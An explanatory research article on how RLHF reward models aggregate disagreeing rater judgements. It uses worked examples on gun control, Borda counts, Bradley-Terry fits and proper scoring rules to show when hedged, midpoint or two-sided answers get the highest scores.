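# Whether reward models trained on rater distributions favour hedged or midpoint answers

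## How rater judgements become a reward, and what counts as a hedged answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for turning a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that people find useful. Developers show the model's answers to people, called raters or annotators, and collect their judgements. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. Then they adjust the language model until it writes answers that score highly. Raters often disagree, and the spread of their judgements on the same answer, or the same pair of answers, is called the rater distribution.

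Unlike disagreement about arithmetic, which usually means that somebody made a mistake, disagreement about gun control means that people want different things. A single score has to represent all these preferences, and it might favour hedged answers because they upset fewer raters. Whether it does depends on how developers combine the judgements and on what "hedged" means, since researchers use the word for at least five kinds of answer.

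### From four raters to one score

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect a broad Second Amendment right to bear arms. Suppose a language model writes two answers, A arguing for stricter laws and B defending gun owners, and four raters read both.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters sometimes score a single answer from 1 to 5, but more commonly they mark on a graded scale which of two answers is better. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to pick one answer even when they found both equally good. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied one dataset of comparisons and one of single-answer scores. In the first, MultiPref, four raters compare each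 of about 10,000 pairs and may call a tie. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer from 1 to 5.

Developers then usually discard some of this detail. They often reduce a graded comparison to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label. They also tend to take a majority vote across raters. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately and treat the minority's votes as noise. They could instead keep every rater's label as a separate training example, or keep the shares themselves (75% for A, 25% for B) as a soft label. Any such procedure for turning many judgements into one training target is an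 aggregation rule.

Even when every label is kept, the reward model receives only the question and the answer, with no information about who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it. In the gun example, the reward model cannot learn that gun owners prefer B and their opponents prefer A. It receives contradictory labels for the same pair and must give each answer a single score.

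The reward model is usually a modified language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The number's meaning depends on the training target, and two targets are the most common.

Suppose the four raters score answer A at 5, 4, 2 and 1. The reward model predicts a score, and its penalty is the average squared distance from the raters' scores. Predicting 4 gives a penalty of (1 + 0 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 3.5. Predicting 3, the mean, gives the lowest possible penalty, (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that, under hidden context, least-squares training converges on the average. An answer can therefore get a middling score without taking a middle position, as A does here, even though no rater gave it a 3 and it is a one-sided argument for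 stricter laws.

**Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model.** Here the raters only say which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores, *r*, into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the rater made. If three of the four raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.10, because the formula then gives A a probability of 0.75. If the raters split two against two, the best-fitting gap is zero. Only the gap affects the fit, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as scores of 11.10 and 10.

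A prior majority vote changes the result. Three against one becomes "A wins", and with that as the only label a wider gap always looks better: the penalty falls from 0.29 at a gap of 1.10 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. With all four labels in the data, the same widening raises the average penalty from 0.56 to 0.80. So the same four people can produce a mild preference or a near-certain one. (This treats the pair in isolation. A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, and under ideal conditions its ranking follows the Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to the alternatives.)

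The last step trains the language model on the score. In the standard version that Halpern and colleagues set out, training rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting too far from where it started. At the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power β*r*, where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With the gap of 1.10, a language model that at first writes A and B equally often ends up writing A 75% of the time if β is 1, which happens to match the raters, and almost 99% of the time if β is 4. So if the reward model scores hedged answers even slightly higher, training with a high β can make the language model hedge most of the time.

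### Five kinds of answer that pass for hedging

The table gives an invented example of each kind, all in reply to the gun question.

| Kind | Possible answer | Usual way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wording | "I'm not sure, but stricter laws may reduce gun deaths." | Word lists |
| Midpoint answer | "People should keep the right to own guns, with a background check on every sale." | A model that classifies stance |
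| Two-sided answer | "Supporters of stricter laws point to gun deaths. Opponents point to self-defence and liberty. People weigh these differently." | Share of viewpoints covered |
| Non-answer | "I don't take positions on political questions." | A "refusal" label, usually from the stance classifier |
| Consensus statement | "Whatever the law says, guns at home should be locked away from children." | Approval counted by side |

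Uncertainty wording changes how firmly a claim is made without changing the claim. The example in the table still takes a side, while the midpoint answer below it expresses no doubt. Word lists are an easy and transparent way to detect such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) read language models' answers to quiz questions, wrote search patterns for the phrases they found, and repeated the process six times until hand checks showed over 90% accuracy. They finished with 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much shorter list ("might", "perhaps", "unclear" and the like) and ignores a match when a negation appears in the three preceding tokens.

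Lists of hedging words tuned to one kind of text can make mistakes on another. A list that includes "may" would count it as a hedge in "Residents may carry a pistol", where it expresses permission. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead uses a language model to extract the hedging phrases, which should handle context better but is harder to audit.

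To find midpoint answers, researchers need a way to classify the position each answer takes. *IssueBench* (2025), a large test of political slant in writing assistance, uses a scale from 1 (only in favour) to 5 (only against), with 3 for "neutral or ambivalent" and a separate label for refusals. Two of its authors labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on 14. The best of 13 language models scored 0.77 out of 1 against those labels, on a measure that weights all classes equally. It mostly confused "only" with "mostly" and almost never mistook one side for the other.

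In the version of the instructions that *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) prints, label 3 covers both neutral description and a roughly balanced list of pros and cons. A two-sided essay therefore gets a 3, and a firm compromise has no other obvious label. A count of 3s shows how often a model avoids both poles, but it doesn't distinguish a model that argues for the centre from one that lays out the debate. *IssueBench* also uses "hedge" in its own sense, for labels 2 and 4, where a text favours one side and briefly mentions the other.

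The distinction matters because the centre is a political position too, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). It may not be a popular one. Only about 5% of the Americans who answered the gun question held the mixed view that regulation is needed and Second Amendment rights should stand.

The idea behind the two-sided answer comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which calls a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it brings together all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of views that public debate treats as acceptable.) To measure this, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 participants write down their own views, vote on one another's statements, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered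 if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on guns. An answer that reflects only the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and the mixed position covers two of the six, for a score of 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it doubles the score to 0.66. This method can distinguish a two-sided answer from a midpoint answer. Among the seven models they could compare with an earlier study of perceived slant, raters tended to see those that covered more viewpoints as *more* slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models is a small sample, but the direction makes sense because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most people's views.

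Coverage also has weaknesses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a whole answer is judged on whether it represents one person's view, an answer that simply takes that person's side often beats one that presents several views. Listing many views is not enough either, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) insists on checking that people actually hold or would defend them.

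Studies define non-answers differently. Fisher and colleagues separate refusal from avoidance, where the model offers a related fact instead of a reply, such as that the states ratified the Second Amendment in 1791. A request for clarification is also a non-answer. *MillStone* (2025) asked models to take a stance and counted refusals to give one. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, counted a response as a refusal when the model refused or avoided a writing task. An essay on both sides could count as a refusal in *MillStone* and as neutral in the Swedish study, so refusal rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

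The labels are also noisy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two models from different developers to classify every answer, and their labels correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's on 700 cases. Fisher and colleagues report 75% agreement in a human check of 15 outputs per dataset. Small differences between models mean little at that level of accuracy.

Unlike the other types of answer, a consensus statement cannot be identified from its text. An answer qualifies only if people who disagree about the issue all accept it. Researchers therefore ask each participant for a position on the issue and count approval separately for each side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, formalise this as "maximum equal approval". Suppose three answers receive approval of 0.9 and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, and 0.5 and 0.5 from the two sides. The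 third is eliminated because both sides approve of the second more. The second is then chosen over the first because it has a smaller gap in approval between the sides.

A two-sided answer does not necessarily pass this test. Stray and colleagues built theirs from one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence that acknowledges trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, but they still had to ask people whether they approved. A refusal might favour neither side and still not get anyone's approval.

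### Two opposite suspicions

Reward models may favour an answer that nobody hates over one that half the raters love. Halpern and colleagues trace this suspicion to an old complaint about voting rules that reward breadth of support, which is that a bland option that many people find acceptable can beat a distinctive one that some love and others hate. If reward models work like that, training should push language models towards midpoint answers, two-sided answers and consensus statements.

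The opposite suspicion is that raters reward confidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may do so even when the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in the datasets they examined marked down expressions of doubt but showed no special preference for emphatic certainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the same concern about reward models, which in its tests scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hesitant one.

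The two suspicions conflict less than they seem to, and both could be true of the same reward model. The first concerns questions like gun control, where raters differ over values. Evidence for the second comes largely from questions with a correct answer, such as the capital of Mauritania, where "maybe" makes a reply less useful. If both are true, a language model trained on that reward model would state compromises with complete confidence.

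Individual raters differ on whether they prefer direct or neutral answers. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant praised an answer on gun control because it "immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat it", while another liked an answer about taxes on the wealthy because it "did not favor either viewpoint".

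## Which answer scores best against a spread of ratings

No single answer can match raters who disagree, so its score depends on how the scoring rule penalises the differences. Suppose ten raters give their positions on gun laws, from 1 (firmly for stricter laws) to 5 (firmly against). Six say 1 and four say 5, and a language model has to reply with one number. The midpoint is 3, which none of the raters gave.

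| Reply | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose six raters give a 1 and four give a 5. A reply of 1 misses four raters by 4 points, so its squared error averages 6.4 over all ten. A reply of 3 misses everyone by 2, for an average of 4.0. The midpoint scores better than 1 here because squaring makes one miss of 4 count for more than two misses of 2. Under absolute error those count the same, and a reply of 1 scores best because moving it towards 5 brings it closer to four raters but further from six. Exact match gives no credit for coming close, so the midpoint scores zero.

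Under squared error, the best reply is the mean, just as it was for a reward model's score. Under absolute error, it is the median, as Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). Under exact match, it is the mode, the most common judgement. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives all three rules. In the gun example, the mean is 2.6, which rounds to 3, while the median and mode are both 1.

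The midpoint's advantage depends on how the ratings are spread as well as on the scoring rule. With nine raters at 1 and one at 5, the mean is 1.4, and even squared error favours a reply of 1. Absolute error can favour the middle if a few raters chose it. With four raters at 1, two at 3 and four at 5, the two outer groups are equal in size, so the median is 3, which has an average error of 1.6 against 2.0 for either pole. Exact match still favours the poles, because each matches four raters and the midpoint matches only two.

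Unequal penalties can move the best reply from one end of the scale to the other instead of to the middle. In the original example, suppose that each point too low is penalised twice as much as each point too high. The average penalty is then 3.2 for replying 1, 2.8 for replying 3 and 2.4 for replying 5, so the best reply moves from 1 to 5.

Gneiting warns that a mismatch between the question and the scoring rule can make a poor forecaster look good. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the process always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median lay far below the mean. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Similarly, a language model that gives moderate ratings may be reporting the mean because its grader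 rewards the mean.

This applies to midpoint answers and to two-sided answers that a stance classifier also labels 3. Expressing uncertainty does not change an answer's position on the scale.

### When the output is a distribution

A model that can reply with shares, such as "60% say 1 and 40% say 5", no longer has to choose one number. A scoring rule for such forecasts is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true shares, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where in 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

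The two best-known strictly proper rules are the log score, which is the penalty used to fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the Brier score:

$$S_{\log} = -\ln p_y \qquad\qquad S_{\text{Brier}} = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Here *p*ₖ is the forecast probability of answer *k*, and *y* is the answer a rater gave. The term *o*ₖ is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. The table shows both penalties, averaged over the ten raters, and the Wasserstein distance, which is common in research on disagreement. Lower is better in every column.

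| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on 1, 40% on 5 (the true shares) | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% on 1, 50% on 5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 20% on each of the five answers | 1.609 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 100% on 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 100% on 3 | infinite | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Proper scoring rules reward spreading probability only as far as the raters' answers spread. The uniform guess scores badly because it puts 60% of its probability on answers that nobody gave. Putting all the probability on the midpoint scores worst or ties for worst.

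Scoring rules differ in how they rank a vague forecast against an overconfident one. The log score prefers the uniform guess to certainty in the majority view, while the Brier score rates them equally. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper also offers only a weak guarantee. For example, a rule that only checks whether a yes/no forecast falls on the right side of 50% is proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this rule cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side, so a model scored by it gains nothing by saying 60% instead of 100%.

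*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If each distribution is made of ten blocks, a uniform guess puts two on each number from 1 to 5, while the raters put six on 1 and four on 5. Turning the uniform guess into the raters' distribution means moving two blocks from 2 to 1, two from 3 to 1 and two from 4 to 5, which takes eight steps, or 0.8 per block. If the guess puts all ten blocks on 1, four of them must move four steps each, or 1.6 per block on average. The uniform guess is therefore half as far from the raters' distribution as a guess that puts everything on the majority rating.

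That ranking assumes that the grader knows the full rater distribution. If the grader instead measures the distance to one randomly chosen rater at a time, the overconfident forecast, which puts all its weight on the majority rating, beats the honest one. It averages 1.6, compared with 1.92 for the true shares and 2.0 for the uniform guess. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) prove that for any sample size, however large, there is some spread-out distribution for which a forecast with no spread scores best. They recommend the Cramér distance, which squares the gaps between cumulative shares. It still gives credit for near misses, and the true distribution scores best even when the data are small samples.

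### Predicting how people will split

LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") is a series of competitions in predicting disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets: sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6, yes/no labels for irony, ratings from −5 to 5 for whether two questions mean the same thing, and labels for whether one statement follows from another. The two tasks were to predict the share of annotators who chose each label and to predict the label a particular annotator gave.

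To score predicted shares, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance on the two rating scales and the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, on the other datasets. These replaced cross-entropy, the log score applied to shares, which earlier research had found to behave counterintuitively. The new metrics are easier to read but bring back the small-sample problem. The irony items have about five annotators each. If one person in ten would call a reply ironic, 59% of five-person panels will contain nobody who would, so the forecast with the lowest expected distance is 0%, even though the true share is 10%. The Manhattan distance can therefore reward a model for ignoring small minorities, which is the opposite of hedging.

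Opt-ICL won both tasks. It is a 12-billion-parameter language model that received examples of an annotator's earlier ratings in its prompt. On sarcasm, its Wasserstein distance was 0.746, compared with 1.170 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent distribution and 1.543 for random guesses. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

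One pair of questions shows why individual annotators matter. Four annotators judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating. The top three systems all predicted each annotator's rating first, then combined the predictions into shares for each rating. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, found that cutting each annotator's examples to one raised the distance on this dataset from 1.20 to 2.27, while removing demographic details made almost no difference. All the test annotators also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well this works for new annotators.

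Opt-ICL's entries also followed the rules for single answers. Sorensen and Choi submitted the median of the predicted distribution where the metric was absolute distance, and the more likely label where the labels were yes/no. When forecasting the shares on two datasets, they also mixed in these single-answer predictions because that scored better on development data. Either the model's probabilities were too spread out, or the metrics gave better scores to forecasts sharper than the true distribution.

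*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses proper scoring rules to train graders that compare two answers. The two language models it trains, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, read a pair of answers and estimate the probability *p* that a rater would prefer the second. The Brier version gives a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the rater preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer it, an estimate of 60% scores 0.76 on average, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0.60. If 95% prefer it, an estimate of 50% still scores 0.75, but 95% scores about 0.95. A grader that always answers 50% therefore loses much more reward when raters mostly agree than when they are closely split.

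Because the expected reward peaks at the true share, this training does not need several labels per pair. Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each against reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, so both methods used 50,000 labels. Reinforcement learning did better. For Gemma, the mean squared gap between the stated and actual shares was 0.076 with the Brier reward and 0.097 with supervised training. The log reward gave 0.093, perhaps because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training less stable.

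Much of the improvement came from correcting the model's confidence. Before training, the gap for Gemma's raw probabilities was 0.116. Rescaling them all by a single number, which never changes which answer the model prefers, reduced the gap to 0.084, about four-fifths of the way to the trained result. Training also raised agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%.

A bigger reservation is that the "raters" were another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested on PandaLM, where three people judged each pair, and the Brier-trained Gemma agreed with them 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. That test used only the majority vote, so it does not show that the model can predict how human raters split. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) separates majority-vote metrics from those that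 compare whole distributions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, may make splits harder to predict. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with RLHF models built on the same base models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The five sets of labels covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the RLVR models came closer to the human shares than the RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning did not seem to be the cause, because RLHF models did better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering.

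Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the RLVR model focused on the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the RLHF model took into account people's different backgrounds. The RLVR model's approach would fit a habit learned from problems with one right answer.

But the high-disagreement test also rewards hedging. A model that always answered 50% could never be off by more than 0.17 on those items. The RLVR models' average errors ranged from about 0.22 to 0.29 across datasets and prompts, and the best average for the RLHF models was 0.19, so always answering 50% would have beaten them all. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes the same weakness in distance metrics and recommends also checking whether a model ranks contested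 items above agreed ones. On random samples, where constant hedging would produce larger errors, the RLVR models came closer to the human shares than the RLHF models in 62% of comparisons and were not significantly worse at telling which items divided people. The results are good evidence that RLVR models commit too strongly on contested items, but weaker evidence that they fail to recognise which items are contested.

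The wording of the question mattered more than the type of training. Ni and colleagues either asked a model what share of annotators would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the replies. Asking for the share matched the spread of annotators' labels more closely in 92.5% of comparisons on the random samples. Counting replies was better for finding the majority label, which makes sense because that is the most likely label and a good model should name it nearly every time.

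### Committed answers in the right proportions

A grader that predicts disagreement is not hedging. "60% of people will prefer A" is a precise claim, and it can be wrong. It also says nothing about the style of A, which might be a fierce argument for stricter gun laws or a careful survey of both sides. Training a grader to make better forecasts does not change a word of the answers it judges. (What happens when developers use such forecasts as rewards is a separate matter, and depends on how they turn a distribution back into one score.)

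Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which annotators split 60 to 40. If the majority label counts as the truth, a model that predicts it with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even though it has missed the disagreement completely.

A language model can also represent disagreement across many replies while making a definite choice in each one. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. About 54% of people chose "a top priority", 34% "an important, but not a top priority", 8% "a lower priority" and 4% "should not be done". Training with cross-entropy pushes the model's probabilities for the four options towards those shares. A model that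 matched them perfectly would choose "a top priority" in about 54 of 100 conversations and "should not be done" in about four.

If the same model had to give one fixed reply and were scored by squared error, the best choice would be the milder "important, but not a top priority". That reply's average error is 0.78, compared with 1.02 for "a top priority", even though most people chose the stronger option.

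Jo's training worked reasonably well. The average Wasserstein distance from the survey shares fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen in training. Jo also collected 100 free-form replies to each of eight other questions, including what the model thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no discernible difference from the original model. This was an informal reading of one very small model, but it suggests that matching the spread of people's choices need not make prose more hedged. However, the trained model was less accurate than the original on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in almost all of the 15 topics Jo reports.

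This works only if the loss compares the model's probabilities with the raters' shares. Scoring each reply separately can penalise a model for matching the raters. In the gun example, a model that gives 1 in 60% of its replies and 5 in the other 40% matches the raters perfectly. Its average squared error is 7.68, which is worse than always replying 1 (6.4) or always replying 3 (4.0). Its exact-match rate is 0.52, against 0.6 for always replying 1. Scoring replies separately therefore pushes a model towards giving the same reply every time, and the choice of scoring rule helps determine whether that reply is the majority view or the midpoint.

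## When a compromise answer wins pairwise comparisons

Most reward models learn from raters' choices between two answers. Raters never place themselves on a scale, so the data contain no mean or median position, and an answer's score depends on how often it wins. A compromise can win often even if it is nobody's favourite. Whether it ranks first depends on the raters' preferences and on which other answers developers showed them.

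The mathematics applies to any answer that most people can tolerate, including midpoint answers, two-sided answers and consensus statements. Wording that expresses uncertainty matters only if it makes an answer more or less tolerable.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers. If 60% of raters prefer L to M and 70% prefer L to R, then L has a Borda count of 0.65.

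The proof is short. Training changes the score of each answer until no small change would reduce the penalty. For an answer *a*, that happens when

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } c)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for *a* in one round against every other answer. The right side is the number of wins the raters actually give it. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted wins, so an answer that wins more must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was working out how to rate tournament players.

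The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so Borda count only approximates its results. The theorem also assumes that the data preserve the raters' disagreements. If developers first reduce each pair's ratings to a majority vote, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority.

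Borda count depends on how each rater orders the answers, but not on how strongly the rater prefers one to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals the average of its percentile ranks across raters. A rater who ranks an answer above 80% of the alternatives contributes 0.8 to that average, whether they love the answer or just find the rest worse.

They illustrate the consequences with an artificial case in which each answer is a number between 0 and 1 and the raters form two equal groups. Both groups value an answer below 0.8 at the number itself. One group values an answer of 0.8 or above at twice its number, and the other values it at zero.

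| Answer | Value to supporters | Value to opponents | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Supporters already rank the safe answer above 80% of the alternatives, so switching to the divisive answer adds only 20 percentile points. Opponents rank the safe answer above everything else and the divisive one tied for last, so the same switch subtracts 90 points. In value, though, supporters gain 1.2 and opponents lose only 0.8. A safe answer needs a value only slightly above 0.45 to outrank the divisive answer at 1. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on such comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the mean.

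Because pairwise comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel, they can also work against a minority when neither answer is a compromise. In the college admissions example, suppose that 80% of the chatbot's customers come from well-off families. Mentioning the Pell Grant, the US aid programme for low-income students, lowers the reply's value by 1 point for each of them and raises it by 20 points for each of the others. (The point values are invented.) The mean gain is 3.2 points, but a reply that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons with one that leaves it out, so the reward model gives it the lower score.

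Borda count does match the mean when raters' values scatter around the mean in the same way for every answer, a condition Siththaranjan and colleagues identify. Ordinary noise might meet this condition, but it fails when a compromise is compared with a divisive answer, because raters agree about the compromise and split over the divisive answer.

A divisive answer can even have majority support and still lose. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value a divisive answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A mild answer is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and a third answer is worth 2 to everyone. The divisive answer has by far the highest mean, 6.0 against 2.8 for the mild one, and it beats each rival by 60% to 40%. But the mild answer beats the third one by 90% to 10%, which lifts its average win rate to 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the divisive answer. (The paper gives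 0.60 and 0.57, because it also counts an answer's comparison with itself as half a win.)

Majority voting would reverse this result. The divisive answer wins both of its contests, so it comes first under the Copeland rule. The same raters judging the same three answers can therefore produce a reward model that favours either the mild answer or the divisive one, depending on whether developers reduce the ratings to majority votes before training.

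### How dislike grows with distance

The examples so far assign values directly to answers. For political questions, it is more natural to place people and answers on a line and assume that people dislike an answer more the further it is from their own position. This assumption alone does not determine whether the middle answer wins, as an invented example shows.

Half the raters are at −1 and half are at +1. They compare a middle answer at 0 with an extreme answer at +1. Each rater chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is the negative of the rater's dislike of it. The middle answer is at distance 1 from every rater, while the extreme answer is at distance 0 from the raters at +1 and distance 2 from those at −1.

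| Dislike grows with | Raters at +1 who choose the middle | Raters at −1 who choose the middle | Middle answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the distance | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| The distance | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| The square root of the distance | 27% | 60% | 44% |

With squared distance, raters on the far side find the extreme answer four times as bad as the middle one and hardly ever choose it. With the square root, they find both answers bad and the extreme one only somewhat worse, so they often choose the extreme one anyway. If the pool holds the middle answer and both extremes, the middle has the highest Borda count under squared distance (0.61, against 0.44 for each extreme) and the lowest under the square root (0.44, against 0.53).

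The square root could fit committed partisans, who might see a compromise as nearly as bad as the other side's policy. Their dislike would then rise steeply at first and level off. People who could accept a compromise but dread the other side's policy would be closer to the squared case.

The difference comes entirely from inconsistent choices. If each rater always picked the nearer answer, the middle answer would win exactly half the time in all three rows, because raters on one side would always choose it and raters on the other never would. Making the dislikes five times as strong has almost the same effect, lowering the middle answer's win rate from 61% to 50.3%.

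When raters choose consistently, the outcome depends on how many hold each position. With 45% at each end and 10% in the centre, the middle answer beats either extreme by 55% to 45%, however raters' dislike grows with distance from their own position. But there may be no raters in the centre, or one side may be too large for them to matter. In the gun survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws. If they always chose the answer nearest to their own position, no middle answer could beat theirs head to head.

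### The other answers in the pool

A middle answer that loses head to head against another answer can still get the top score, because Borda count also includes its wins against the other answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers L, M, R and the other 40% rank them R, M, L. Developers then add *m*, a slightly worse version of M that every rater ranks just below M.

| Answer | Borda count without *m* | Borda count with *m* |
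|---|---|---|
| L | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| M | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *m* | – | 0.33 |

Preferences among L, M and R haven't changed, and L still beats M by 60% to 40%. But M is now also compared with a weaker version of itself, which it beats every time, and this lifts it into first place. With nine weaker versions instead of one, M's Borda count would be 0.91. Adding weaker versions of L would help L in the same way.

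This could matter in practice because the answers that raters compare usually come from a language model. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many variants of a few basic answers, so how often each basic answer appears reflects the sampling as much as anyone's preferences. A model that already writes mostly middle-of-the-road replies would fill the pool with them, and the best of these would easily beat the many weaker ones. The reward model would then push the language model further toward middle-of-the-road replies.

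The effect depends on raters noticing that *m* is worse. If they could not tell M from *m* and split evenly between them, M would stay at 0.50 and L would still win.

One proposed remedy weights each answer in the loss by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that near-copies share a weight. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy barely changes the other scores. The proof requires raters to be almost indifferent between near-copies, and they are not almost indifferent between M and *m*. If those two share one weight, M's lead over L shrinks by two-thirds. Developers also have to decide when two answers count as close, which is awkward for hedged answers. "Stricter laws reduce gun deaths" and "stricter laws may reduce gun deaths" are nearly identical as text, but the difference between them is what a study of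 hedging is meant to measure.

A majority vote on each pair would keep L first with or without *m*. L's supporters could also put L back in first place by lying. If they all claimed to prefer *m* to M, M's Borda count would fall to 0.47 and *m*'s would rise only to 0.53, while L would stay at 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. A compromise is an obvious target because it is often the main rival to both sides' favourites.
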